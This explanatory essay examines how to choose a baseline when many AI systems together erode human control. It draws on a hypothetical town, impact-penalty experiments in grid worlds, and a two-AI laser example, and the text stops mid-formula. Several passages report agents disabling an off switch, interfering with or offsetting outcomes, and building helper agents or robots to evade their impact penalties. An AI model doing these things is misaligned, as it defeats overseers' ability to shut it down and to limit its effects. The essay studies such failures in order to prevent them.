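# Choosing a baseline for judging one AI system when many together erode human control

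## The question, the candidate baselines and a worked example

A baseline is the actual or imagined state of affairs that someone compares with the actual world to measure an effect. Drug researchers compare treated patients with patients on a placebo, and ecologists compare a dammed river with the same river before the dam. Measuring how much an AI system reduces human control also requires a baseline. Choosing one is often easy for a single system, but when many systems each remove a little control, several plausible baselines give different answers. Under some of them, no system counts as responsible even though the total loss is large.

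### Why an effect needs a baseline

Statisticians define an effect as a comparison. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) sets out a framework in which a person who may or may not take a drug has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. The causal effect is a comparison of the two, such as the difference Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the one that did not happen has to be inferred.

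Claims of harm have the same structure, though ordinary speech tends to hide it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, formally define harm for use in automated decisions. They start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. But "without it" rarely specifies what to compare the action with. Suppose a doctor gives a patient no treatment, against clinical guidelines, and the patient dies. The natural comparison is with the treatment the guidelines prescribe, and on that comparison the doctor did harm. Now suppose a bystander with no duty of care also does nothing. Although the conduct and the death are the same, the natural comparison here is with doing nothing, which makes the harm zero, and the bystander merely failed to help.

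Richens and colleagues hold that the bare question "was this harmful?" has no general answer and that the person asking it must supply the default action. They offer no general method for choosing one. Some theorists require more than a comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds the condition that the person affected must also end up below some default level of well-being.

### Control, optimizers and small steps

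Human control is people's practical ability to decide, reverse decisions and change course. Counting the options still open to them gives a rough measure of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes a loss of this kind, in which people have fewer ways to influence central systems as those systems exclude them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that control comes in degrees and that one group may keep it while another loses it, so anyone counting options has to specify whose they are.

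*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasizes people's ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, which a bare count also misses. On this view, the gravest danger is permanently losing the means to revise those arrangements, and an AI that merely does a job people used to do need not be a threat. A useful example should therefore include a threshold for that loss as well as a count.

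An optimizer is a system that selects actions because they score well on some objective. Examples are a route planner that picks the shortest predicted journey and software that sets a shop's prices to raise its margin. Neither objective includes who gets to decide, and people can lose their say just by handing the choice over.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why this might add up to a serious loss of human control: economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed people's labour and thought, and AI could gradually remove that need without any system seizing power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the decreases in control may be too subtle for anyone to detect before human authority is gone.

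### Four baselines

The non-deployment baseline is the world as it would have been if this one system had never been used. Of the candidate baselines, it is the closest to the statistician's Y(0). It doesn't specify what everybody else does in that world, and the assessment depends heavily on what the assessor assumes they do.

The fixed-date baseline is the state of the world at a chosen past date, used for every later assessment. An assessor needs only good records to apply it. Its drawback is that the total includes every change since that date, whatever its cause.

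The moving baseline is the state of the world just before each new system arrives, so earlier losses count as normal. This pattern is well known in fisheries science, where experts judged badly depleted stocks against the stocks they remembered from the start of their careers, which earlier fishing had already reduced.

The joint baseline is the world as it would have been if no system in a stated group had come into use. Epidemiologists have long needed a similar baseline. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, describes population A, where some people receive a vaccine, and population B, where nobody does. The overall effect of the vaccination programme is the difference between the average outcomes in A and B. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people within A would miss part of that effect, because vaccinated people also protect their unvaccinated neighbours.

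### The town example

Imagine a town whose residents can make or reverse 100 decisions themselves: the bus timetable, the price of water, the school's admissions rule, the order in which the clinic sees patients, and so on. Fifty AI systems arrive one after another. Each is an optimizer, does its job competently and takes over one decision, so that after *n* arrivals the residents hold 100 − *n*. They need at least 60 to be able to change course. Below that number they lack the budget, the trained staff or the committee votes to take decisions back. (The figures are invented, and real decisions are not interchangeable, but the arithmetic is easier if they are.)

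After the fiftieth arrival the residents hold 50 decisions. How much of the loss an assessor charges to one system depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Comparison | Loss charged |
|---|---|---|
| Non-deployment, other 49 systems fixed | 51 decisions without the system, 50 with it | 1 |
| Non-deployment, a rival would have replaced it | 50 without the system, 50 with it | 0 |
| Moving | for the last arrival, 51 just before and 50 just after | 1 |
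| Fixed-date, set at the opening date | for the last arrival, 100 then and 50 now | 50 |
| Joint, all fifty systems | 100 with none of them, 50 with all | 50, to the group |

The two non-deployment rows differ only in what the assessor assumes other people would do. In one, the other 49 systems stay as they are and nothing replaces the missing one. In the other, everyone responds as they really would have, so a rival firm sells the town an equivalent product and the town loses the decision anyway. If each of the fifty systems had a rival ready to replace it, an assessor using the second baseline on one system at a time would assign each a loss of 0, even though the town had lost half its decisions.

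*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay on disasters with no single culprit, compares robust agent-agnostic processes to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going, and the straggler soon tries to rejoin them. The essay argues that competitive pressure to automate could work similarly, so that shutting down individual AI systems would not be enough to stop it.

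None of the fifty systems takes an alarming share when judged against the moving baseline. Suppose the town bans any system that would take more than 2 per cent of the decisions residents still hold. The first system takes 1 in 100 and the last takes 1 in 51, or 1.96 per cent, so all fifty pass.

Using the opening date as the baseline overcounts instead. The tenth system to arrive gets a charge of 10 and the forty-first a charge of 41, and the fifty charges sum to 1,275 decisions, although the town only ever had 100. So the charge cannot be each system's own contribution. It makes more sense as a measure of the town's state on the day a system arrives.

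The fixed-date and joint figures agree in the table only because nothing else happens in the town. Suppose the county government had also taken five other decisions from the residents, for reasons unrelated to AI, leaving them with 45. The loss measured from the opening date would be 55, but the joint figure would still be 50, because the residents would hold 95 decisions without the systems and 45 with them. The joint figure also depends on which systems are in the group. For the last ten arrivals alone, in the original town, it is 10.

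### The forty-first arrival

After forty AI systems have arrived, the residents still hold 60 decisions, which is enough to change course. The forty-first leaves them with 59, which is not enough. An assessor who compares the day before each arrival with the day after will find that the forty-first system took away the town's ability to change course, while the fortieth and forty-second took away only one decision each. But all the systems did the same thing, and the forty-first differs only in its order of arrival.

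Once all fifty systems are in place, removing the forty-first leaves the residents with 51 decisions, nine fewer than they need to change course. Removing any other system instead gives the same result. With the others held fixed, no single system affects whether the residents can change course, but removing all fifty would let them do so.

The apparent paradox arises because "what if this system had not come?" and "what if none had come?" are separate questions, and the answers to the first need not add up to the answer to the second. They do add up for the number of decisions, since fifty losses of 1 make 50, but not for the ability to change course.

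Statisticians often rule out such cases by assumption. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* explains that assuming no interference lets a researcher write each unit's potential outcomes in terms of that unit's own treatment, ignoring the treatment of others. A town with many AI systems doesn't fit that assumption well, because how much one system harms the residents depends on which others are there. If each of fifty systems can be present or absent, there are 2⁵⁰ possible towns, more than a thousand trillion. Even if only the number of systems matters, there are 51. The assessor therefore has to specify which of the other 49 systems are present before "the town without this system" can serve as a baseline.

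A default level of well-being helps less than one might hope. If the level is 60 decisions, the first forty systems do no harm on the day they arrive, because the residents are still at or above it. After the fiftieth arrival the residents are below the level, so whether those forty systems have done harm depends on what counts as a cause. The usual comparative account relies on the but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. By that test, none of the fifty caused the loss of the residents' ability to change course. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* departs from the usual account here too, by not relying on the but-for test alone.

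### Three purposes

People want baselines for different jobs, and a figure that serves one of them may be useless for another.

One use of a baseline is to shape a system's behaviour in training. Engineers can subtract an impact penalty from an AI agent's reward when it moves the world away from the baseline. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Vika (2020) explains that the baseline represents what happens by default, so that the agent is not penalised for changes it did not cause. The default is often the agent doing nothing, which Vika likens to its never having been deployed. A baseline for this use should be judged by the conduct it would reward. A system penalised for every departure from the town's state on its opening day has a reason to obstruct the residents' own reforms, however accurate the records of that day are.

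An official deciding whether to permit a deployment, by contrast, must act beforehand, on a forecast, and can usually approve or refuse only the system under review. (Richens and colleagues likewise separate an action's expected harm from the harm it actually caused.) At the tenth application in the town, the official sees the residents going from 91 decisions to 90, with plenty to spare. Whether that tenth system contributes to a disaster depends on applications that nobody has filed yet. At the forty-first, the danger is plain, but the applicant can fairly complain that forty others got permits to do the same thing. Refusing the forty-fifth is too late to help, because the residents are already down to 56 decisions.

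Assigning responsibility afterwards is easier in one respect, because the facts are known, but each contributor can point to the others. This problem arose in the UK Supreme Court case *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), about insurers' liability for losses in the Covid-19 pandemic. One policy covered interruption to a business following a notifiable disease within 25 miles of its premises. The trial judges thought that in a wide outbreak it would be difficult or impossible to show that the local cases had changed how the authorities or the public reacted. They reasoned that if the policy covered only the effects of local cases, cover would fail because the outbreak was so wide. The Supreme Court rejected their reading of the clause and treated the causal link as a separate question.

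*Responsibility and blame*, a paper on the logic of causation, measures each contributor's responsibility for such an outcome. When a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining votes could change the result. The paper defines a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change first, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the town, nine other systems would have to be removed before removing one more brought the residents back to 60, so each of the fifty has a degree of responsibility of 1/10 for the loss of their ability to change course. The forty-first system has the same degree as the first. The fifty degrees add up to five rather than one, so a court could not use them as they stand to divide damages.

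## Penalties for side effects in small simulated worlds

An agent trained with an impact penalty learns to do whatever keeps the penalty low, so its behavior soon shows what its baseline rewards. Researchers have run such agents in tiny simulated worlds, and most of the terms they use come from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind.

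These agents learn by reinforcement: they try actions, receive a numerical reward and come to favour the actions that earn more of it. A reward for one task leaves out everything else. An agent whose only reward is for crossing a room quickly will knock over a vase that stands in the way, and a designer who adds a penalty for vases still has the lamps to think of. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract one general penalty for disturbing the world, so that at each step the agent receives

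r − β · d(s; b)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, b is the baseline state, and d measures how far s deviates from b. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. It works as a price rather than a ban. An agent whose job is to make an omelette has to break eggs, and a large task reward will cover the cost. The few seconds saved by walking through a vase will not.

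The designer chooses b and d separately, and each can go wrong in its own way.

### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began work, so it is a fixed-date baseline.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. This is a small-scale version of the non-deployment baseline. (Armstrong and Levinstein had earlier proposed a variant in which nobody ever switches the agent on.)

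*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline. This is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, with its earlier actions unchanged. It closely resembles the moving baseline, since whatever the agent did earlier counts as normal.

Krakovna and colleagues built small worlds to expose the faults of each baseline. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent incurs a penalty if the person eats the sushi, because that permanently changes the world from its starting state. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off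 the belt, which stops the person from eating. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The inaction baseline removes the incentive, because the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

In another world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase is a deviation, and the agent receives a penalty at every step. Once it has collected the reward, it can end the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, a problem called offsetting. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives only one penalty, when it lifts the vase, because from then on the baseline also contains an intact vase.

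### Measuring the deviation

An obvious choice for d, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which asks how many other states the agent can still get to. Let R(s, x) stand for how easily the agent can reach state x from state s. If the best route takes n steps, R is γⁿ, where γ is a number slightly below 1, and if there is no route, R is 0. (With γ set to exactly 1, only the existence of a route matters.) For a world with N states,

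d(s; b) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

where the sum runs over every state x. Take a room with two vases, which has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, both broken. Set γ to 1. From "both intact" the agent can reach all four. After breaking the first vase it can reach two, so d is 2/4. After breaking both it can reach one, and d is 3/4. The cruder measure gives 1 in both cases.

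The formula sets negative terms to zero, so newly gained options cannot offset lost ones. Gains could offset losses in a plain count of options, like the count of decisions in the town example.

Attainable utility, the measure that Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies M reward functions other than the agent's own, and the measure compares how well the agent could do on each of them from the two states:

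d(s; b) = (1/M) · Σ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|

Here Vᵢ(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s under the i-th function. The idea is that serious damage gets in the way of many goals at once, so the designer does not need to know which goals matter. For example, spilt paint hampers every job that needs a clean factory floor. Turner and colleagues generated their functions at random and found that as few as five prevented the side effect in one of their worlds.

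The bars in the formula mark an absolute value, so attainable utility penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A designer can set either measure to penalize only losses or both losses and gains, and this choice matters a great deal for human control.

### What the agents did

The experiments used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table estimating the long-run reward for each action in each state and updates it as it learns. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β between 0.1 and 300, kept the one that did best on a score that was hidden from the agent and reflected what the designers really wanted, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers). Choosing β this way makes the failures more informative, since none of the eight values prevented them. It also makes the successes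 look slightly better than they would in practice, because a real-world designer has no such score to tune against.

For relative reachability and attainable utility the results were as follows.

| World | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | takes the dish off the belt | leaves the dish alone | leaves the dish alone |
| Vase | saves the vase | in most versions, saves the vase and then puts it back | saves the vase |
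| Box | moves the box safely | moves the box safely | moves the box safely |

In the box world, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer path leaves it movable. The cruder measure failed there under every baseline. It passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could never return to the starting state, whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's behavior.

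One version of relative reachability also avoided offsetting under the inaction baseline. When γ is 1 and only losses of reachability count, the agent incurs no penalty for lifting the vase, because it can always put it back, and so it has no penalty to undo.

### Delayed effects

The plain stepwise baseline misses some delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage too, so the agent is never penalized for it.

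The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The designer compares two simulated futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting from the actual state and the other from the baseline state. The vase travels to the end of the belt and breaks only in the first future. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later time, whereas Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later times, giving less weight to more distant times.

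Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that these rollouts freeze the agent after the action under review, so an agent that jumps, for example, cannot plan its landing. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next.

Rollouts also measure the effect of only one action at a time. In the town, even a penalty computed with a perfect simulator would not blame any one system for ending the residents' ability to change course, because the other forty-nine would end it anyway.

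### The off switch

Krakovna and colleagues tested the case closest to human control, a world in which an off switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal unless the agent disables the switch. Under the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties counted only lost options, but not when they counted all changes.

An agent that does nothing is switched off and has no options left. Compared with that baseline, staying on can only add options, so a penalty on lost options is zero, while a penalty on all changes in options is large.

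However, the pattern did not hold in another test world, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Penalizing every change can also discourage useful changes along with harmful ones.

Krakovna and colleagues had no off-switch results for the stepwise baseline, because their way of calculating rollouts did not work in this world. Turner and colleagues did get results. When they used rollouts and penalized all changes, their agent accepted shutdown even though it then could not reach the goal. When they penalized only losses, it disabled the switch. It also disabled the switch when they left out the rollouts, because the agent can still do so after one idle step, so idling hardly reduces its options. In a simplified calculation, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 without a rollout. With a rollout, which allows comparison with actual shutdown, the penalty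 is 250 at the discount factor they used in their experiments.

The two papers report different results for the starting-state baseline. In every version that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent left the switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it unless the penalty weight was very high. Tuning may explain the difference, since Krakovna and colleagues could choose a high penalty weight (β) for this world, while Turner and colleagues used one default weight throughout.

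A moving baseline in the strict sense would compare the world with its state just before the action. In a comment on Vika's post about baselines, Turner objected that this creates a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is running and could keep running, so letting someone switch it off would count as a huge change.

All these measures are based on what the agent can do, and none directly measures what people can do. Suppose a system takes over the town's bus timetable. It can now bring about more states, so it is not penalized for lost options. A penalty on all changes does apply, but only because the system's own options have grown. If it instead arranges for another company's system to run the timetable, its own options may not change, and then neither penalty reflects the residents' loss. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a related loophole in which an agent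 that is penalized for gaining power builds a second agent, outside its control, that gains the power instead.

### Undoing harm and undoing the task

The stepwise baseline did best in these tests, but Krakovna, the 2018 paper's lead author, later argued against it. Writing as Vika, she gave the example of a car on a straight road. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving by default towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The rollout predicts the collision, so the agent receives a penalty for it when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no further penalty, while braking would probably add one. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one in which the car never set off, which gives the agent a reason to stop at the light.

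Braking here is a desirable form of offsetting. Offsetting was a problem in the vase example because the agent undid what its task was meant to achieve. A baseline that rules out all offsetting would also prevent an agent from reversing its own harmful side effects.

The same trade-off appears if a single agent takes over fifty of the town's decisions, one per step, and d counts the decisions the residents have lost. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each takeover, 50 in total, and nothing afterwards. Under the inaction baseline, its penalties add up to 1,275 over the fifty steps, as the fixed-date penalties did, and it receives another 50 at every later step until it starts giving decisions back. The inaction baseline inflates the total, but its continuing penalty gives the agent a lasting reason to return control, which the stepwise baseline does not.

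Vika proposes keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. If the agent receives a reward for every step at which the vase is intact, it no longer benefits from putting the vase back on the belt. Where that isn't feasible, the designer can restart the inaction baseline each time the agent collects a reward.

Lindner and colleagues raise several objections to rewarding completed tasks in this way. Many tasks have no clear finishing point. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the harm that comes with completing the task. The most serious objection for human control is that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the problem of offsetting remains unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

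How long ago the change happened also matters. Naiff and Goel think some short-term offsetting is desirable, such as closing a door on the way out. But they warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because other people have since made plans around it. A town that dismissed its bus schedulers years ago would gain little from getting the timetable back overnight.

### Rewarding future options

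In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reasoned that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do other things in the same place. They tried to derive the penalty from this idea by giving the agent extra reward for remaining able to complete a future task. For each task, the program chose a state for the agent to reach, at random from all the possible goal states.

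On its own, giving the agent credit for future tasks it could still complete brought interference back. If a person is about to eat some food, every future task involving that food will become impossible, so the agent does better by taking the food away. To prevent this, the baseline compares the agent with a hypothetical second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. If the real agent needs n steps to finish the future task and the hypothetical one needs n′, the credit is γ to the power of whichever number is larger. The real agent therefore gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway.

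The paper also formally defines interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if it can do better by departing from the default policy when the task reward is removed and only the extra reward for future options remains. The authors proved that their filter removes this incentive in deterministic worlds, where each action has one possible result. The right comparison is harder to define when chance is involved. If a visitor has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase, the agent should not save the vase when the visitor was going to break it, and should not break it itself when the visitor wasn't. The agent would need to know what would have happened on that particular occasion, and the authors saw no way to find this out except in a simulation.

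In the sushi world, the agent interfered once per episode on average without the filter and never with it. The exact method also caused no side effects in the three other worlds where it could run. It ran out of memory in the largest world, which had three boxes and three coins. A small neural network that approximated the method could handle that world, but it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

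### Is doing nothing a sensible default?

In a grid world, "do nothing" means standing still, which is usually harmless. But Krakovna and colleagues noted that if an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If that crash is the baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help, as Lindner and colleagues observe, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver mid-journey. Following the road would be a better default, but somebody has to specify such a default separately for each task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions Kosoy's proposal that the reference point be an agent that always delegates to a human, though this is for judging performance rather than impact. Inaction becomes a worse baseline as people come to depend on a system. If software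 runs a town's water supply and nobody else knows how to, the town loses its water when the software does nothing, so almost anything the software does will look good by comparison.

Researchers on an online forum argued over a similar case, in which the question was how much other drivers affect someone on an ordinary commute. The stepwise baseline compares those drivers with ones who suddenly pass out at the wheel. That would fill the roads with wrecks, so everyone who merely keeps driving counts as having an enormous effect on the commuter. One participant preferred to compare the drivers' behaviour with what the commuter expected, which makes normal driving count for roughly nothing. Someone replied that an inaction baseline could instead have the other drivers stay at home. But the roads would then be empty, and compared with that, the commuter constantly loses out by not being able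 to speed along them. It is also unclear when the inaction should begin, since a person's life doesn't divide into episodes.

The expectation baseline matches how people ordinarily use the word "impact" better than the other baselines do, and its proponent offered it as an account of that usage rather than as a penalty for training. It would be a poor guide in the town, because by the fortieth arrival the residents would fully expect a forty-first, and under this baseline a system that everybody expects has no effect.

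Other people's behavior raises two further problems. The grid worlds contain no developers, but if a real AI agent sat idle, its developers would probably decide that the design had failed and try another, so the agent's inaction would still have effects. People also respond to what an agent does. If their responses are left out of the penalty, the agent can avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage, but if they are included, the agent has a reason to limit what people do.

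### Larger worlds and language models

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states and using a simulator to work out the baseline. The 2⁵⁰ possible towns form 2¹⁰⁰ pairs, or about 10³⁰.

Attainable utility scales better because it needs only a handful of goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied it to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife is a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With a single random goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. These worlds are much more complex than a room with a vase, but they are still simulated grids.

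Progress since then has been modest. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline for its side-effect penalty. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes impact measures as limited to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require observing the state of the world and advanced agents work in environments that can't be fully observed. Chaotic environments, where small disturbances grow, are another obstacle. Lindner and colleagues explain that in these environments the world after any action will look very different from the world after none, so a heavy penalty stops the agent from acting and a light one may allow real harm.

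*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) comes closest to applying the idea to language-model agents. Before the agent acts, several weaker overseers score both the proposed action and a cautious default, such as deferring or doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the scores, and its weight rises after a bad outcome. On a modified set of programming tasks, weak overseers constrained a stronger agent that was working against them. The method is similar in form to attainable utility but does not calculate future options, and it operates while the agent is in use rather than during training. Like the stepwise baseline, it compares only one action with one alternative at that moment.

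Most work on language-model agents no longer uses an imagined world as a baseline. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) surveys tests for risky behaviour and software guards that restrict an agent's actions, including one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects against what the user authorised. It gave eleven language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted every change the user had not permitted. Such changes occurred in 15.2 per cent of runs, with rates for individual models between 5.5 and 25.9 per cent. When the request was ambiguous and the model should have asked a question first, the overall rate was 38.8 per cent.

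Checking whether a system had permission is much easier than checking a counterfactual, and it flags an assistant that forwards the wrong email. In the town, it would flag none of the fifty systems if the residents had approved each one.

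## Two low-impact AIs aiming a laser, and other systems whose effects combine

Each grid world had only one agent. When several systems work together, each can keep its own penalty near zero even when their combined effect is large. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) describes a case where the designers want this combined effect.

### A penalty and a blocked signal

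Their proposal gives an AI the utility function

U = u − μR

which has the same form as the penalized reward in the grid worlds, with u for the task score, R for the impact penalty and μ for its weight. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no success at the task can pay for an enormous impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a non-deployment baseline, the world in which nobody manages to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they route the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI must keep the world where the signal gets through similar to the world where it does not. Armstrong and Levinstein concede the usual weakness of such a baseline, that people who found the AI still off would probably try again, so the AI would need some further device to make it disregard the second attempt.

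One proposed way of computing R uses a list of millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of their values. An AI that seized power would disturb many of these quantities at once. Because R compares probabilities, it stays small when the AI has a large effect that nobody could have predicted, such as tipping a very close election by serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits.

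A penalty this strict may leave the AI with nothing useful to do. Lowering μ step by step until the AI acts is risky, because the first setting at which it acts might already be dangerous.

### Alice and Bob

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth that a correctly aimed laser could deflect. A single low-impact AI would not help, because deflecting the asteroid would have an enormous impact on the world. They therefore have one AI, Alice, supply the x-coordinate for the laser and another, Bob, supply the y-coordinate. Each AI's utility depends only on worlds in which the other is off.

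In the worlds used to measure Alice's impact, no correct y-coordinate arrives, so the laser misses whatever Alice does. Giving the correct x-coordinate therefore changes almost nothing and adds almost no penalty, but it raises Alice's task score, so Alice gives it. Bob gives the correct y-coordinate for the same reason. In reality both AIs are on, so the laser hits the asteroid and the planet is saved, even though each AI has a low impact by its own baseline.

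Neither AI needs a false belief for this. Alice can be nearly certain that Bob is on. Armstrong's post *Utility vs Probability* explains the method, known as indifference. When Alice compares two actions, the expected advantage of one over the other is

P(Bob on) × (advantage if Bob is on) + P(Bob off) × (advantage if Bob is off).

If the designer multiplies Alice's utility by zero in every world where Bob is on, the left-hand term disappears. Alice then ranks actions exactly as it would if it were certain that Bob was off, although its probabilities have not changed. This is enough only if Alice can't influence whether Bob is on. Otherwise the designer must also adjust the utilities so that Alice gains nothing by interfering with Bob.

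A commenter on *high impact from low impact*, an informal version of the example, pointed out that the asteroid hits in the worlds Alice cares about, so harm that would come only after it hits adds nothing to her penalty. The commenter imagined Alice running a Ponzi scheme and selling it only to people who would not withdraw their money before the asteroid struck. A follow-up post, *high impact from low impact continued*, describes a flaw that its author calls critical. Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinates if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Her penalty covers only what the robot does if Bob is off, but Bob will actually be on.

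The AIs also have to stay ignorant of each other. If Alice and Bob were robots that could meet, each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it work. Armstrong and Levinstein expect such robots to come up with complicated explanations for what they see, and their behavior would probably become undefined.

### The patch for a series of AIs

Near the end of the paper, Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the separate decisions of a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, even if no single AI does. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. They say this patches one particular problem but doesn't prove that no others remain.

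But indifference also lets Alice and Bob hit the asteroid. It stops an AI from planning around the others, for instance by doing half of a harmful job and leaving the rest to another AI, but their effects can still combine, and indifference guarantees that no AI's penalty includes the combined effect. The laser's designers wanted the effects to combine, but the town's residents do not.

If each of the town's fifty systems were indifferent to the other forty-nine, each would assess its own takeover as reducing the residents' decisions from 100 to 99, and all fifty would go ahead. The patch would also remove a useful warning. Without it, the forty-first system would find that its takeover cut the residents' decisions from 60 to 59, and a penalty for ending their ability to change course would stop it. But that warning depends on the systems arriving in sequence. If all fifty start on the same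 day, no single system determines whether the residents lose that ability.

### When individual charges add up

Let N be the set of all the systems, and let v(S) be the loss when only the systems in S are present. The joint loss is v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set.

With a moving baseline, the loss attributed to each arrival is the total loss just after it minus the total loss just before it. When these differences are added, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the joint loss, provided nothing else changes between arrivals. In the town, (100 − 99) + (99 − 98) + … + (51 − 50) = 50. The same holds for the residents' ability to change course, where the forty-first arrival is assigned a loss of 1 and the other forty-nine are assigned 0. So a moving baseline hides the total only if each loss is approved separately and nobody adds them up.

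Percentages are harder to combine. Under the town's 2 per cent rule, each loss is a share of the decisions that remain. Those fifty shares add up to about 69 per cent, although the residents lost only half of their decisions. The correct method is to multiply the fractions of decisions that survive each step, which gives 99/100 × 98/99 × … × 50/51 = 1/2.

If we charge each system i by removing it while the others stay, its charge is the joint loss v(N) minus the loss without i. These charges sum to the joint loss when each system adds the same amount whatever the others do. When the effects interact, the sum can be far from the joint loss, as an example with two systems and a harm of size H shows.

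If a harm of size H needs both systems, removing either one prevents it, so each is assigned H and the total is 2H. If either system is enough to cause the harm, it still happens when one is removed, so each is assigned 0. Comparing each system alone with an empty world, as Alice and Bob do, produces the opposite errors: the total is 0 when both systems are needed and 2H when either is enough.

| | Charge with the other system present | Charge with the other system absent | Joint loss |
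|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs both | H each, 2H in all | 0 each, 0 in all | H |
| Either is sufficient | 0 each, 0 in all | H each, 2H in all | H |

The laser example belongs in the top row, except that the outcome is a benefit instead of a harm. Alice gets all of the credit for the deflection if the baseline has Bob on, and none if it has Bob off.

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) produced both failures in one simulation by changing a single number, m. Four agents move along a graph, and each chooses the upper or lower level at every step. The team earns a point at a step if at least m agents choose the lower level and loses a point otherwise. All four always choose the upper level, so the team gets the lowest possible score. When m is 1, any agent could have prevented the whole shortfall alone,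 and blaming each for the improvement it could have made gives a total of four times the actual shortfall. When m is 2, no agent could have improved the score alone, so the total blame is zero.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result in 1953. Imagine the systems arriving one at a time, charge each for the loss it adds on arrival, and average its charge over every possible order of arrival. For n systems this gives

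φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

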